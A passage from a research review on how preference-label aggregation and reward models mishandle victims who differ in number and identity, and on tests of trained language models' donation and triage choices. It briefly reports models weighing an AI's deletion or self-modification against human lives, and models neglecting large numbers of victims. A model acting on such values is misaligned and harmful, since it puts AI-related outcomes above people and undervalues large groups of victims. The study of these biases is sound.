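In the cycle, every answer wins 70 comparisons against one rival and 30 against the other. All three therefore have 100 wins and get the same score, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, since no set of scores can reproduce a cycle.

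The compressed case has no cycle, but the three percentages are still inconsistent with the Bradley-Terry model, in which odds multiply. If A beats B by 4 to 1 and B beats C by 4 to 1, A should beat C by 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. Raters chose A only 70% of the time. With 150 wins for A, 100 for B and 50 for C, the best fit puts adjacent scores about 0.76 apart. This ranks the three correctly, but it predicts the most agreement on A and C, the pair on which raters agreed least.

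Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that scores can match the data exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. This condition has the same form as ratio consistency, but it concerns how often people choose an answer rather than how many people they would trade for one person.

The reversed case is a rounded version of one of Xing's examples. Most raters prefer A to B and A to C, so A should come first. But B beats C so often that B has 128 wins to A's 120, and the fitted model ranks B above A.

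Xing explains such data by proposing that some differences are harder to notice than others. Raters may split evenly because two answers are equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that few raters spot. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in quality. If an answer mentions 200 victims in half a sentence, raters might split evenly only because half of them missed that detail.

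Real votes contain cycles, but the effect seems small. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two chatbots. The part of the voting pattern that no set of scores could represent made up 4.2% of the total, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance, and the difference was statistically significant. These votes were combined across many questions and voters to compare whole chatbots, so they don't show how often people's judgements about a single harm form a cycle.

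### A numbed rater fits perfectly

Suppose three answers propose rescue plans that would save 100, 400 and 900 people. One rater values each plan in proportion to the number of people it saves, and another in proportion to the square root of that number. Both sometimes choose the plan they value less, more often when two plans seem close in value. The table scales their values so that both choose saving 400 people over saving 100 equally often.

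| Rater | 400 over 100 | 900 over 400 | 900 over 100 | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 73% | 84% | 94% | 0, 1, 2.67 |
| Square root | 73% | 73% | 88% | 0, 1, 2 |

The Bradley-Terry model fits both raters exactly. Their odds multiply as the model requires, so the fit gives no sign that either has made a mistake. But the reward model learns from the second rater that going from 400 lives saved to 900 is worth no more than going from 100 to 400. During training, the size of a reward gap determines how strongly the language model shifts towards the better answer, so it shifts no more strongly towards saving 900 lives over 400 than towards saving 400 over 100.

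The same is true of other steady biases. Xing shows that if raters consistently favour a certain format, the scores absorb this preference without any loss of fit. They would also absorb a fixed bonus for answers that help a named victim. A developer who checks only how well the reward model predicts new labels would miss both biases.

The example also depends on the raters' slips. Without them, both raters' labels would be identical, and no finite scores would fit best because widening the gaps between scores would always improve the fit slightly. Fitting the model estimates how much better an answer is from how often people choose it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone will choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. The model would give these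 two improvements equal weight. Real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so developers can't observe the frequencies directly.

### Three groups and four rules

One person could have given all the labels discussed so far. Suppose a rescue team can reach only one of three places, and three answers each recommend a different place.

- On a **bus**, forty pupils have broken legs. The request includes their class photograph.
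- In a **cellar**, three people are dying. The request says nothing else about them.
- On a **farm**, a girl called Lena will lose an arm. The request describes her in detail.

The raters fall into three groups, and everyone in a group gives the same scores out of 100.

| Raters | What matters most to them | Bus | Cellar | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Number of people | 70 | 55 | 40 |
| 35% | Severity of the harm | 30 | 70 | 50 |
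| 25% | Knowing who the victims are | 60 | 10 | 100 |

Every rater has a clear ranking without cycles, but the result depends on how the developer combines the rankings. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

| Rule | Bus | Cellar | Farm | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 53.5 | 49 | 58.5 | Farm |
| Median score | 60 | 55 | 50 | Bus |
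| Borda count | 52.5% | 55% | 42.5% | Cellar |
| Majority vote on each pair | Beats cellar, 65% to 35% | Beats farm, 75% to 25% | Beats bus, 60% to 40% | None |

The farm has the highest mean largely because the smallest group uses more of the scale. If the developer stretches each group's scores to run from 0 to 100, the cellar has the highest mean, narrowly ahead of the bus. Stretching makes sense if the groups just use the scale differently, but it would erase a real difference if the smallest group cares more about the choice. The median limits the influence of extreme scores, so the farm's median would be the same if the smallest group had given it 51 instead of 100.

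The majority labels form a cycle even though no individual rater's labels do. This is known as Condorcet's paradox. If the developer keeps only the majority label for each pair, the reward model will give all three answers the same score and so won't favor any of the places.

A single rater who picks whichever place wins on two of three factors (number, severity and identification) would produce the same cycle. Muñoz notes that majority rule ignores intensity in either case. Multiplying one person's strength of preference by a million wouldn't change the result. A rule that adds up scores would count that strength and could never produce a cycle.

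*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair only if there are no such cycles. With three answers, about 6% of all possible mixtures of raters produce a cycle. If raters draw their rankings partly at random and no answer is overwhelmingly better than the rest, the chance of at least one cycle quickly approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. However, one cycle among hundreds of answers may affect only a few of them.

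### What happens when developers discard disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared several ways of combining labels by training models on the combined labels. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to requests about gender, and the raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. They then trained seven language models to be less toxic using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The table shows the average change in toxicity, as scored by another AI model.

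| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Mean rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than taking a majority vote, but it also gave about three times as many labels to train on. The set with full agreement had less training data because it left out most of the answers. Comparing the mean rating with the majority vote is fairer because both give one label per answer, and the mean still did clearly better. This is some evidence that majority voting discards useful information. It doesn't show that the mean is the right rule for trade-offs between victims, where the aim is less obvious than reducing toxicity.

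Combining several criteria into one label can also settle a disagreement between them without anyone noticing. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, originally scored answers on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. A popular version keeps only which answer was better overall. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 of that version's pairs. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the overall label 73% and 75% of the time, while a scorer trained on safety data agreed only 45%. Because 45% is close to the 50% expected by chance, the labels may mostly be unrelated to safety rather than opposed to it.

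### Why the fitted model follows the Borda count

In the rescue example, a developer who keeps every pairwise label and fits a Bradley-Terry model will get the Borda ranking, which puts the cellar first. The model will predict that 52% of raters prefer the cellar to the bus, but only 35% do.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this happens whenever the reward model's input lacks something that affects the labels, provided raters compare all pairs equally often. They call the missing information "hidden context". It can be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, or a passing mood.

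Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and slightly prefer answers that don't discuss Pell Grants, a US programme for low-income students. A minority badly need this information. Averaging how much each answer helps would favour mentioning the grants, but the Borda count favours leaving them out, because it counts how many people prefer an answer and not how much it matters to them.

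Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the fitted ranking still matches the ranking by average value. Ordinary labeling mistakes may therefore do little damage when there are enough labels. The result doesn't cover disagreements like those in the rescue example, because the groups' scores vary much more for the cellar and the farm than for the bus.

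The Borda count also depends on which answers the developer chooses to compare. Suppose the dataset contains a second answer that recommends the cellar in slightly different words, and raters are evenly split between the two versions. The bus beats each cellar answer 65% of the time and the farm 40% of the time, so it now averages 57%, while each cellar answer averages 53%. The added answer makes the bus win instead of the cellar, though no rater changed their mind about the three places.

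Raters can also exploit the rule. In the original example, the group that cares most about knowing the victims gets its least favourite result, the cellar. If its members falsely claimed to prefer the bus to the farm, the bus's Borda count would rise to 65% and the team would go to the bus instead. Paid raters may have little reason to do this, but users who know their feedback trains a chatbot might have a reason.

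### How much value the labels lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value can be lost by learning only from choices. They assume each answer has a value between 0 and 1 for each user, and each user's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any model could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means users might get only half the average value that was possible.

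The result depends on how reliably people choose the answer they value more, which a number β describes. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β ÷ 2) × (e^β + 1) ÷ (e^β − 1).

When β is 5, people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time. At that value, this limit is about 2.5. More reliable choices make the limit worse because when people almost always choose the answer they prefer, how often they choose it no longer shows how much they prefer it.

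For large β, the distortion of standard RLHF is at least about twice this limit, even if training can move the language model any distance from its starting point. If the model has to stay close to that point, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. These are worst cases that the researchers constructed to make the methods fail, so typical losses may be much smaller.

Distortion is also a problematic measure for judgements about harm, because value in these proofs means value to the people who use the model or label its answers. In the rescue example, the people with most at stake are in the bus, the cellar and the farm, and none of them is a rater. A method with no distortion would satisfy the raters as much as possible on average, but if the raters are numbed to large numbers of victims, the result will also give those victims too little weight.

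Whitfill and Slocum propose collecting the missing information directly. They prove that no method using only choices can always find the model a developer likes best. For example, two developers could agree about which answer is better for every question, but one could care most about medical questions and the other about style. Their labels would be identical, even though they might want different models.

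Their solution is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five raters gave over 25,000 of these valuations, and said each took about 6–10% longer than a simple choice. The researchers then trained one model on the valuations and another on the choices alone. Both models scored the preferred answer higher about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each case counted in proportion to the sum offered, the model trained on valuations did better, by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse where the answers differed only in style, as one would expect if it had learned to focus on more important improvements.

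This approach is promising for ordinary chatbot answers, but it could fail badly when there are many victims. In the bird survey, the amounts people offered barely rose when the number of birds grew a hundredfold. A reward model fitted to such amounts would accurately reproduce this weak response.

### Rewards with a spread

A reward model can give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this approach. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested two versions of the approach on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models received no information about which standard applied to which pair.

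Researchers measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one when a request was designed to trick a chatbot. An ordinary reward model did so 25% of the time. A version that estimated a range of scores for each answer did so 32% of the time when answers were ranked by their average score, but only 13% when they were ranked by the low end of the range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was about two percentage points below the ordinary model's. The improvement therefore came from avoiding answers that might be very bad, which requires an estimate of the range.

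The same caution can have odd results when raters disagree about victims. If the developer ranks the three rescue answers by their lowest score from any group, the farm comes first with 40, followed by the bus with 30 and the cellar with 10. Lena's arm would take priority over three lives because a quarter of the raters gave the cellar a very low score.

Pairwise choices may also not contain enough information to show what the different groups think. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of these methods, reports a proof that developers need rankings of at least three answers to identify hidden types of rater. In the rescue example, the percentages for the three pairs could come from three groups with firm views or from one group that chooses partly at random. If there were three groups and raters ranked all three places, only three of the six possible orders would appear, which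 would reveal the groups.

### Models that can represent a cycle

A general preference model gives each answer several numbers instead of one and predicts the winner of a pair from both answers' numbers. It can therefore predict that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, show that such a model can have difficulty representing an answer that beats every member of a complicated cycle. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary Bradley-Terry score to the part that handles cycles.

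They tested the models on RewardBench 2, where a reward model usually has to pick the best of four answers.

| Average score | Bradley-Terry | General preference model (best version) | Hybrid (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model (Gemma, 2 billion parameters) | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Larger model (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The hybrid's lead is small. When Huang and colleagues removed parts of its design to check that they were useful, one version of the larger model improved by up to 0.6 points, so a lead of 0.9 could partly be luck. A small lead fits the evidence from Chatbot Arena that cycles make up little of people's votes. The hybrid also needs little extra computing because it processes each answer once, whereas older models that read both answers together have to run separately for every pair.

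A model that can represent a cycle still needs a way to choose an answer. Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average. In the rescue example, it recommends the bus 50% of the time, the farm 30% and the cellar 20%. The fitted reward model ranks the cellar first, although Nash learning recommends it least often.

Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that Gölz and colleagues show to be possible. Liu and colleagues prove that it mixes answers only when no single answer beats every other by a majority. If one answer wins every comparison with 51% of the vote, Nash learning always gives that answer, and the other 49% of raters have no influence. When it does mix answers, two people who describe the same emergency may get different advice. Such variation is reasonable for restaurant recommendations, but it would be hard to defend in an emergency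 like the one in the cellar.

Another option is to give different groups of users different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantees of Nash learning to every group on a list the developer chooses beforehand, even if the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning, so it got about 93% of the value of its best single choice instead of 78%.

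The method has to know which groups each user belongs to, both during training and afterwards. It is also better suited to choices like coffee, where each person can have what they prefer, than to rescues. If a chatbot adapts its triage advice to the user's values, whether the three people in the cellar survive may depend on who asks.

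## What trained models do when victims differ in number and identity

A reward model can learn a consistent bias in its labels without fitting them any worse, so a developer might first notice the bias in the finished chatbot's behavior. Researchers have started asking language models the questions that psychologists ask people. In the studies covered here, trained models divided imaginary money, chose between outcomes or answered moral dilemmas. The results show a fair amount about how models respond to victims, but much less about why they respond that way.

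### Sixteen models with five dollars each

The largest test is Raiyan's study of the identified victim effect. In March and April 2026, Raiyan ran ten experiments on 16 models from nine companies and collected 51,955 usable answers. Most prompts told the model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could give any whole number of dollars to Save the Children.

In the first experiment, some prompts described one hungry child, such as Rokia, and others gave figures about food shortages affecting millions. Both kinds of prompt closely followed the appeals in *Sympathy and callousness*. On average, the models gave $4.06 to the child and $3.79 in response to the figures, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations of the answers (d = 0.22). This difference varied widely between models.

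| Model | One child | Statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Raiyan describes the overall effect as about twice the human one, using Lee and Feeley's average, which corresponds to a d of 0.10. But that comparison means little if the true human effect is close to zero, as the reanalysis by Maier and colleagues suggests.

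The headline figure of 0.22 for the models is also doubtful. An appendix splits the experiment's 3,726 trials by temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. It reports effects of 0.24 for 876 trials at temperature 0 and 0.10 for 2,850 trials at temperature 0.7. Weighted by number of trials, these average about 0.13, close to the disputed human average. The 0.22 figure seems to cover only about half the trials.

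The most extreme results are the least reliable. Kimi K2.5's results come from only 35 trials, and the results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B changed direction with temperature. GPT-5.2 gave the child 40 cents more at temperature 0 but a dollar less at 0.7. GPT-OSS-120B gave the child 40 cents less at temperature 0 but $2.20 more at 0.7.

Nearly all of the averages for each model and temperature are also multiples of 20 cents. One would expect this if each appeal had five versions and a model always gave the same whole-dollar amount for a given version. In that case, 100 trials of one model would contain only about ten independent answers, and some of the differences between models might come from a handful of texts.

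Gemini 2.5 Flash and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B gave the $5 maximum every time, so the experiment couldn't detect an effect in either. Without these two models, the overall effect rises from 0.22 to 0.27.

### From one child to three million

Another experiment set the number of hungry children at 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000. The models gave an average of $3.29 for one child and $2.38 for three million, a fall of 28%. Raiyan calls this psychophysical numbing, but a fall in the total gift is closer to compassion fade. Under numbing, the value function is concave and would still rise with each extra victim.

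The prompt about one child named her as Amara, aged six, while the prompts about larger groups gave no names, so part of the fall may have occurred because she was identified. A $5 gift also makes a visible difference to one child but almost none to three million, so a model could give less to the larger group even if it would call the larger famine far worse when asked.

A further experiment separated number from description by using either one sick child or eight.

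| Average gift | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Not described | $3.33 | $3.13 |
| Fully described | $3.60 | $3.59 |

Describing the victims raised gifts to groups slightly more than gifts to single children, the opposite of what Kogut and Ritov found in people. But the models gave no more to eight children than to one, as in the large human replication by Majumder and colleagues. This is evidence that these models neglect numbers when they allocate a small sum, and it doesn't depend on a difference in names.

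Models also differed in how much their gifts depended on the number of victims. That number explained 33% of the variation in gifts from Llama 3 70B and none for Qwen3-235B or IBM's Granite.

Models gave more to a single victim than to millions even when they saw the two causes side by side. When they could split $5 between Rokia and a fund for a food crisis affecting millions, they gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28 on average, and kept the rest. Most people in Erlandsson's studies chose the larger group when they had to pick, but those groups were small enough that the same budget could treat everyone in them.

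### Prompts that widened or closed the gap

In Raiyan's sixth experiment, asking models to reason before answering widened the gap between their responses to the child and to the statistics, although the same request often improves their work on mathematics and logic.

| Instruction to the model | One child | Statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
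| Think about how the victims feel | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved and welfare per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Raiyan suggests that once a model has written one sympathetic sentence, the next is likely to be even more sympathetic, but didn't analyse the models' reasoning to check. The models could instead have favoured Rokia because they were reasoning about effectiveness. The step-by-step instruction also asked how many people the gift could help and what the most effective use of the money would be, and only Rokia's appeal explained how a donation would help. Hart and colleagues noted the same flaw in the original experiment.

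The utilitarian instruction closed the gap by raising gifts in response to the statistics by 40 cents and gifts to the child by only 15 cents. In *Sympathy and callousness*, by contrast, people who thought carefully gave less to Rokia and no more in response to the statistics. But the instruction told the models fairly directly which considerations to use, so the result shows that they can follow it, but not that they would weigh victims this way unprompted.

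A short lesson on the identified victim effect widened the gap between the models' gifts to the child and to statistical victims from 36 cents to 54. They gave the child the same amount as before but gave the statistical victims 18 cents less. Raiyan likens this to the human result, but the lesson given to people had lowered gifts to the child and left gifts to statistical victims almost unchanged. The models could describe the effect correctly in about 94% of cases, so ignorance wasn't the problem. Even when told the bias was irrational and asked to give consistently, they still showed an effect of 0.27.

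In all but the first of the ten experiments, the model was told that it was a participant in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". A model trained on psychology papers about Rokia may simply be reproducing what they report about how people behave. That would be a problem for researchers who want to use models in place of human participants. It also makes these nine experiments weaker evidence of what the same model would recommend to an aid agency that asked for advice.

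### Does preference training amplify the effect?

Raiyan argues that it does, because raters reward answers that sound empathetic. The main evidence is the pair of Llama 3 70B models in the first table. The effect was 0.47 in the base version, which had learned only to predict text, and 1.38 in the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to answer requests.

In dollars, the two models favored the child by almost the same amount. The base model gave the child 86 cents more than it gave in response to the statistics, and the tuned model gave 99 cents more. At temperature 0.7, where both models have results, the gaps were 75 and 80 cents. The tuned model's d is about three times as large mostly because d divides the gap by the variation in answers, and the tuned model's answers varied less.

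The $5 ceiling could bias this comparison in either direction. The tuned model gave the child $5 every time, so its gap might have been wider with a higher limit, but the limit also removed variation, which pushed d up. The data fit a large amplification hidden by the ceiling about as well as they fit no amplification.

Even a clear difference between the two models wouldn't show that preference labels caused it. Instruction tuning usually includes written example answers as well as RLHF, and the two versions can also differ in their data. Raiyan acknowledges this and calls the comparison suggestive. The smaller Llama pair doesn't help, because the tuned version always gave $5 and the base version often failed to answer in a usable format.

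Raiyan also cites the contrast between GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, which showed no effect. The two models differ in size, but the experiment doesn't show that the larger one had more preference training. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.6 have had extensive training beyond text prediction, yet they leaned towards the statistical victims, which Raiyan also attributes to their alignment. If alignment can explain an effect in either direction, these results can't test whether it amplifies the bias.

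### Exchange rates between lives

Raiyan asked models to name a sum, while *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked them to choose between two outcomes. Each prompt described two states of the world, such as saving a child from a terminal illness and saving an AI model from deletion, and required the answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because an undecided model often picks the same letter whichever option it stands for.

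They then fitted a utility to every outcome. Their method resembles the Bradley-Terry model but treats each utility as a bell curve with its own average and spread. The chance of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where μ is the average, σ² is the variance and Φ converts the result into a probability. Such a model fitted the choices of larger language models well. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, so by that test their choices were highly consistent.

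To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number saved, N, and fitted a curve for each country of the form

utility = a × ln(N) + b.

From these curves they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This ratio depends heavily on how flat the curve is, not only on how the model values each life. Suppose one Japanese life has a utility 2.3 points higher than one American life. If the slope a is 1 for American lives, ten of them make up the difference, because ln(10) is 2.3. If a is 0.5, it takes a hundred. A model that barely responds to numbers will therefore seem to hold extreme views about nationality, even if its preference between one American life and one Japanese life is mild.

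The logarithmic curve fitted the data closely, though the researchers left out cases where it didn't. The curve implies that going from 100 lives to 1,000 matters no more than going from one to ten. But these utilities, like a reward model's scores, come from how often one option beats another, so part of the curve's shape may reflect how consistently a model picks the larger number rather than how much value its choices place on each extra life.

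Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries but allowed "indifferent" as an answer. GPT-4o's answers then valued lives in different countries equally. Erlandsson's participants likewise showed some preferences only when they had to choose. But training might have taught the model to answer "indifferent" on sensitive topics, so the forced choices may still reveal a preference, though they can't by themselves support a ratio of ten to one.

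Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results held up when they translated the questions, changed the wording or inserted unrelated software logs. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the writing task during which models answered. Five models compared 50 outcomes, either in a neutral setting with no writing task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but rankings within the category of human lives were less stable. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions in three of the other settings, including the neutral one.

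For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. This figure probably overstates the instability. Trhlik and colleagues set "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by the other's, so when the divisor is small, a slight shift in it changes the ratio a lot. If the divisor moves from 0.2 to 0.5 while the other utility stays at 2, the ratio drops from 10 to 4. The ratios also aren't numbers of lives, because each outcome about human life involved one death or one year of life.

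In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between the amounts for two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. They conclude that no single utility function faithfully reproduces the models' answers. This is the same kind of failure as the ratio inconsistency in health surveys, and a model can show it even when its choices almost never form a cycle.

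*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that models didn't produce better work when the outcome at stake was one they ranked highly, though urging them to make an effort did improve their work. A model's choices between "A" and "B" may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, and developers who worry about its triage advice would learn more by testing that advice directly.

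### Dilemmas and self-driving cars

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports a different inconsistency. The first study compared models' answers to 22 dilemmas, some of which set a good overall result against a moral rule, with those of 285 Americans. The models endorsed inaction over action more often than people did. Most models also tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice even when the physical act was the same.

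That fails the consistency test for question format and also matters for any test of sensitivity to numbers. If a model refuses to push one person off a bridge to save five, or to save 500, it may be ignoring the number, following a rule against killing, or favouring the answer "no". A test would need some versions in which saving more people requires inaction, and some in which it requires the answer "no".

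The Moral Machine tests this more cleanly, because its scenarios vary the number of people and whether the car must swerve. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave up to 10,000 of these scenarios to 75 model configurations. Takemoto measured how much each of nine factors, such as age, species and number of people, changed a model's choices, then calculated the distance between the model's nine figures and the human ones. A tenfold increase in model size cut this distance by about 21%. Models that reason at length before answering were about 16% closer to people than others of the same size.

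This doesn't show that larger models respond to numbers as people do, because the distance combines all nine factors. A model could move closer on age and species while moving away on number. The measure for number also compares only "more" with "fewer", so for models and players alike, it can't show how much weight each extra death gets. A model could also resemble the players of an online game without being consistent.

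*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) held the number of people fixed and changed how the scenario described them. They gave 22 instruction-tuned models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help someone, then added a vivid detail such as "terrified screams", spelled out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, or made the victim a relative. Each change typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

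On average, the models responded most to the spelled-out consequences. In a survey of 132 people, participants responded most to the family tie (12 points), then to the vivid detail (10 points). So description affects models even when the number of victims stays the same, but they don't simply copy the human pattern. The added details may also have changed the facts a little, since a person who is screaming may be in more danger than one who isn't.

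### What would show that the labels are responsible

A finished chatbot's behaviour can come from the text it first learned to predict, from example answers, from preference labels or from written guidelines that a developer uses in training. Most of the studies above tested only finished chatbots, so they can't show which of these sources produced the behaviour. The base Llama model favoured the described child by 86 cents before any training on preference labels, which shows that text alone can be enough to produce this preference.

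Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble each other, and they suspect the reason is overlapping pretraining text. Raiyan suggests that written principles explain why Claude Opus 4.6 leaned slightly towards the statistical victims. Neither study tested its explanation, which would require changing one possible cause while keeping the others fixed.

| Main cause | What an experiment should find |
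|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The base model shows the pattern, and changing the labels or guidelines hardly affects it |
| Preference labels | The pattern changes when only the labels change, and in the same direction |
| Written guidelines | The pattern changes when only the guidelines change |

A developer could fine-tune one base model on a single set of example answers and make several copies. Each copy would then go through RLHF on the same pairs of answers, but with different labels on the pairs about victims. One set of labels could follow the total number of lives, another could follow the square root of that number, and a third could favour whichever victim has a name. Each set of labels would need several training runs, because even runs on identical labels can produce different models.

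The tests should use new stories, since Rokia's is probably in the models' training data, and should offer more than $5 so that answers don't cluster at the maximum. The base model may not answer in the right format, so researchers could measure the probability it gives each possible answer. They should also score the test answers with each reward model. If the reward model favours named victims but the chatbot doesn't, the later training did not pass on the bias.

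Mazeika and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 choices between outcomes, labeled by a larger model playing American citizens. On new questions, the trained model's agreement with the simulated citizens' majority rose from 73% to 91%, so labels can change which outcomes a model chooses. But the labels came from an AI, the training copied them directly instead of using a reward model, and the experiment didn't isolate the number or identity of victims.

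Showing that labels can cause a pattern also doesn't show that a company's actual labels caused it. To test that, someone with access to the original data would have to find the bias in the labels, rebalance them and retrain the model. Removing the comparisons about victims might not be enough. If raters favour warm, personal answers to questions about homework and break-ups, a model could learn to respond warmly to any individual it reads about, and so give more to Rokia even if no label compared her with anyone else. The experiment would therefore need another copy of the model, trained on labels that no longer reward warmth but keep every judgement about victims.

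## Ways of correcting inconsistent labels

If a developer finds that its preference labels give too little weight to large groups of victims, it could ask raters a different question, trust some raters more than others, train its models in a way that tolerates wrong labels, or estimate the raters' bias and correct for it. Each method needs stronger assumptions about what raters get wrong than the one before. Researchers have tried all four, but apparently never on labels for cases where the number of victims varies.

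### Asking for the parts separately

A harm score combines judgements of how many people could get hurt, how badly, and how likely it is. A developer can ask for each judgement separately and combine them itself. Engineers already do something similar. *Construction Safety Risk Modeling and Simulation* (2016) multiplies the number of injuries linked to a hazard by a severity score, which has five levels from pain to death, and then weights the result by how often workers encounter the hazard.

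Suppose a rater compares two chatbot answers. One tells the manager of a public pool to add far too much chlorine, and the other tells a user that two medicines are safe to combine when they aren't. The developer has set the severity of a death at 1 and the severity of a week of sore lungs at 0.01.

| | Pool | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 200 | 1 |
| Chance of harm to each | 5% | 20% |
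| Severity per person | 0.01 | 1 |
| Expected harm (the product) | 0.1 | 0.2 |

By this rule, the answer about medicines is worse. With 2,000 swimmers, the pool's expected harm would be 1, and the answer about the pool would be worse. A rater who is numb to large numbers can still write "2,000", so numbing no longer distorts the total. People can also argue about the rule, and if the developer decides that sore lungs should never outweigh a risk of death, it can change the rule without collecting new labels.

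Raters should be asked about probability separately because people often neglect it. Baron describes a study in which people said how much of their life expectancy they would give up to avoid a cancer treatment that might cause impotence. Their answers were about the same whether the chance of impotence was 40% or 80%. Beliefs about the facts also affect ordinary preference labels. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, changed people's preferences between an AI agent's actions by changing what they believed about the agent's abilities. A rater who likes a self-driving car's short route along a cliff may do so because they trust the car more than other raters do.

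The drawback of calculating expected harm from separate estimates is that their errors multiply. If a rater's estimates of the number of people and the probability are both twice as high as they should be, the expected harm is four times too high. Someone also has to set the severity weights, and people were inconsistent about those in the health surveys. But a developer can check a short list of weights much more easily than thousands of separate scores.

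Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, built a system that rates harm in parts. A language model lists everyone an answer could affect, the actions that could harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. It grades each effect by likelihood (three levels), extent (four levels) and whether the effect is immediate. The harm score is the sum, over all effects, of

action weight × likelihood weight × extent weight × immediacy weight,

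with benefits counting against harms at a discount. On public tests of recognising harmful requests, the system got an average score of 81.2 out of 100, well above the best specialised competitor (71.7) and about level with GPT-4 (81.6).

SafetyAnalyst doesn't record how many people an effect would reach. A family and a city can each appear as one entry in its list, so poisoning a reservoir scores higher than poisoning a well only if the model lists more kinds of people or worse effects. Adding the number of people seems feasible. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses MIT data on 1,498 AI incidents, which have separate fields for severity and the number of people. But the severity ratings are only ranks, so someone would have to turn them into weights before multiplying them by the number of people.

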